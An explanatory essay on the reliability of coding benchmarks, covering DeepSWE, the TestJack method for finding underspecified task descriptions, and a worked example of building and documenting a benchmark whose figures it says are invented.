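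OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It reasons that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do. Someone who writes the description and tests together can make them match. Each task also has its own description, and at first there is no published fix that a model could have memorised.

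Datacurve's DeepSWE takes this approach. Yao and colleagues describe it as 113 original tasks set in 91 existing projects, with handwritten tests meant to accept any working solution. Using a system called TestJack, they still classed 29 of the 113 task descriptions (25.7%) as underspecified.

TestJack examines solutions that have already passed a benchmark's tests. An AI agent reads the task description and a solution, looks for requirements that the solution may have missed, and writes a new test for each one. The reference solution must pass each new test. A second agent then checks that the test follows from the description and doesn't just copy a choice made in the reference solution.

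If a solution fails one of these tests, the fault may lie with the solution or with the description. When the description states the requirement q outright, TestJack blames the solution. When q is only implied, TestJack looks at what other models did. A model "skips" q if most of its passing solutions fail the new test, and

ρ(q) = models that skip q / models with at least one passing solution

If ρ(q) is at most 1/2, most models inferred the requirement without being given it, so TestJack still attributes the failure to the solution. If ρ(q) is above 1/2, TestJack classifies the requirement as ambiguous. It classifies the whole description as underspecified if at least one requirement is ambiguous.

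One of the 29 tasks involves Textual, a toolkit for building terminal programs. It asks for a flag called `is_following_end`, but the description doesn't specify whether the flag should be true when the user is at the end of the text and automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution makes it false in that case, but all 30 solutions that Yao and colleagues examined make it true, which is just as sensible. Adding one sentence to the description would remove the ambiguity.

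The official DeepSWE tests don't check this case, so all 30 solutions passed. TestJack looks only for behaviour that the official tests leave unchecked, so the same applies to every ambiguous requirement it finds. This evidence doesn't show that any of the 29 descriptions is underspecified in the sense used for the other benchmarks, because TestJack assumes that the official tests never require more than the description does and so can't detect that defect. The 25.7% figure is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, and these ambiguities don't lower any model's DeepSWE score.

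The count itself is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues point out that models may skip a clear requirement because their training never rewarded untested behaviour, or because they share a misreading. The study covered at most six models from three companies, so a habit common to one company's models could tip the majority. The new tests came from a version of TestJack that saves work by reusing tests written for one solution on all the others. On DeepSWE, the full version confirmed only about half of this version's rejections. I'd treat the 29 tasks as a list of descriptions worth rereading.

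TestJack's results also suggest that careful authors can still write tests that check too little. The full version rejected 43.5% of the DeepSWE solutions that had passed, compared with 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified. The higher rate doesn't show that DeepSWE's tests are worse, because its tasks are longer and have more requirements to miss. New tasks still need the same review as old ones, and later models may train on their solutions once the tasks are public.

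### A worked example

Suppose a builder has 1,000 merged pull requests that change test files. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Change | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 |
| Check links to issues | −340 | 660 |
| Run the tests | −240 | 420 |
| Check that each report belongs to its task | −4 | 416 |
| Sort out report groups | −7 | 409 |
| Review reports and tests | −30 | 379 |
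| Check the repairs | −4 | 375 |
| Write new tasks | +15 | 390 |

A script finds that 300 pull requests cite no issue and 60 cite several. In 20 of the 60, the extra issues are duplicates, so the builder keeps those 20 pull requests and drops the other 40. The next step removes 240 candidates because the project won't compile, no test fails before the fix and passes after it, or the results change between runs. These two steps come first because they need little human time.

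The builder then compares reports with code changes and finds ten wrong reports. Six are easy to correct, but the other four belong to tasks with no suitable report. Among the remaining 416 tasks, 12 pairs share a report. The builder removes seven tasks by merging four pairs and keeping only the earlier task in three others, then writes separate descriptions for the tasks in the last five pairs.

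Reviewers now judge each report and its tests. Reviewing 409 tasks would take about 430 hours at the pace of the SPICE researchers. The reviewers accept 289 tasks and find problems in 120. They describe the missing behaviour in 50 reports, loosen the tests of 40 tasks, and delete 30 tasks that they can't repair fairly.

The repairs need checking too. Twelve of the 50 rewritten reports reveal part of the fix, so the builder rewords nine and deletes the other three tasks. Five of the 40 loosened tests accept a solution known to be wrong. The builder can correct four of them and deletes the fifth task. That leaves 375 tasks, compared with 289 if the builder had deleted everything the reviewers flagged.

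Finally, the builder checks whether the mix of tasks has changed. Before the review, 100 of the 409 tasks (24.4%) involved changes to more than three files. Now 80 of 375 (21.3%) do. Adding fifteen new tasks of this kind, written from scratch and reviewed like the rest, brings the share back to 24.4%.

The finished benchmark has 390 tasks. If it kept both tasks from each of the five pairs with separate descriptions, its tasks come from 385 sources. A score that counts each source once would give each task in those pairs a weight of one half.

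### What to publish

Other people can check these decisions, or make different ones, only if the builder publishes the records behind them:

- The project name and number of every issue and pull request behind each task, including duplicates and any links that the builder corrected.
- A group label for tasks that began with the same report, even if they now have separate descriptions.
- Each reviewer's ratings and reasons for every task, along with the final verdict.
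- The number of tasks removed at each step and, where licences allow, the removed tasks themselves with the reason for each removal.
- The original and current text of every rewritten report, the changes to its tests, and a version number for the whole benchmark.

The version number should cover the grading software as well as the tasks. Yao and colleagues recorded the exact version of each benchmark they audited, and for SWE-Bench Pro they recorded the dataset and the grading software separately. When a new version changes any task or test, the builder should rerun some older models on it so that readers can tell how much of any score increase comes from the repairs.
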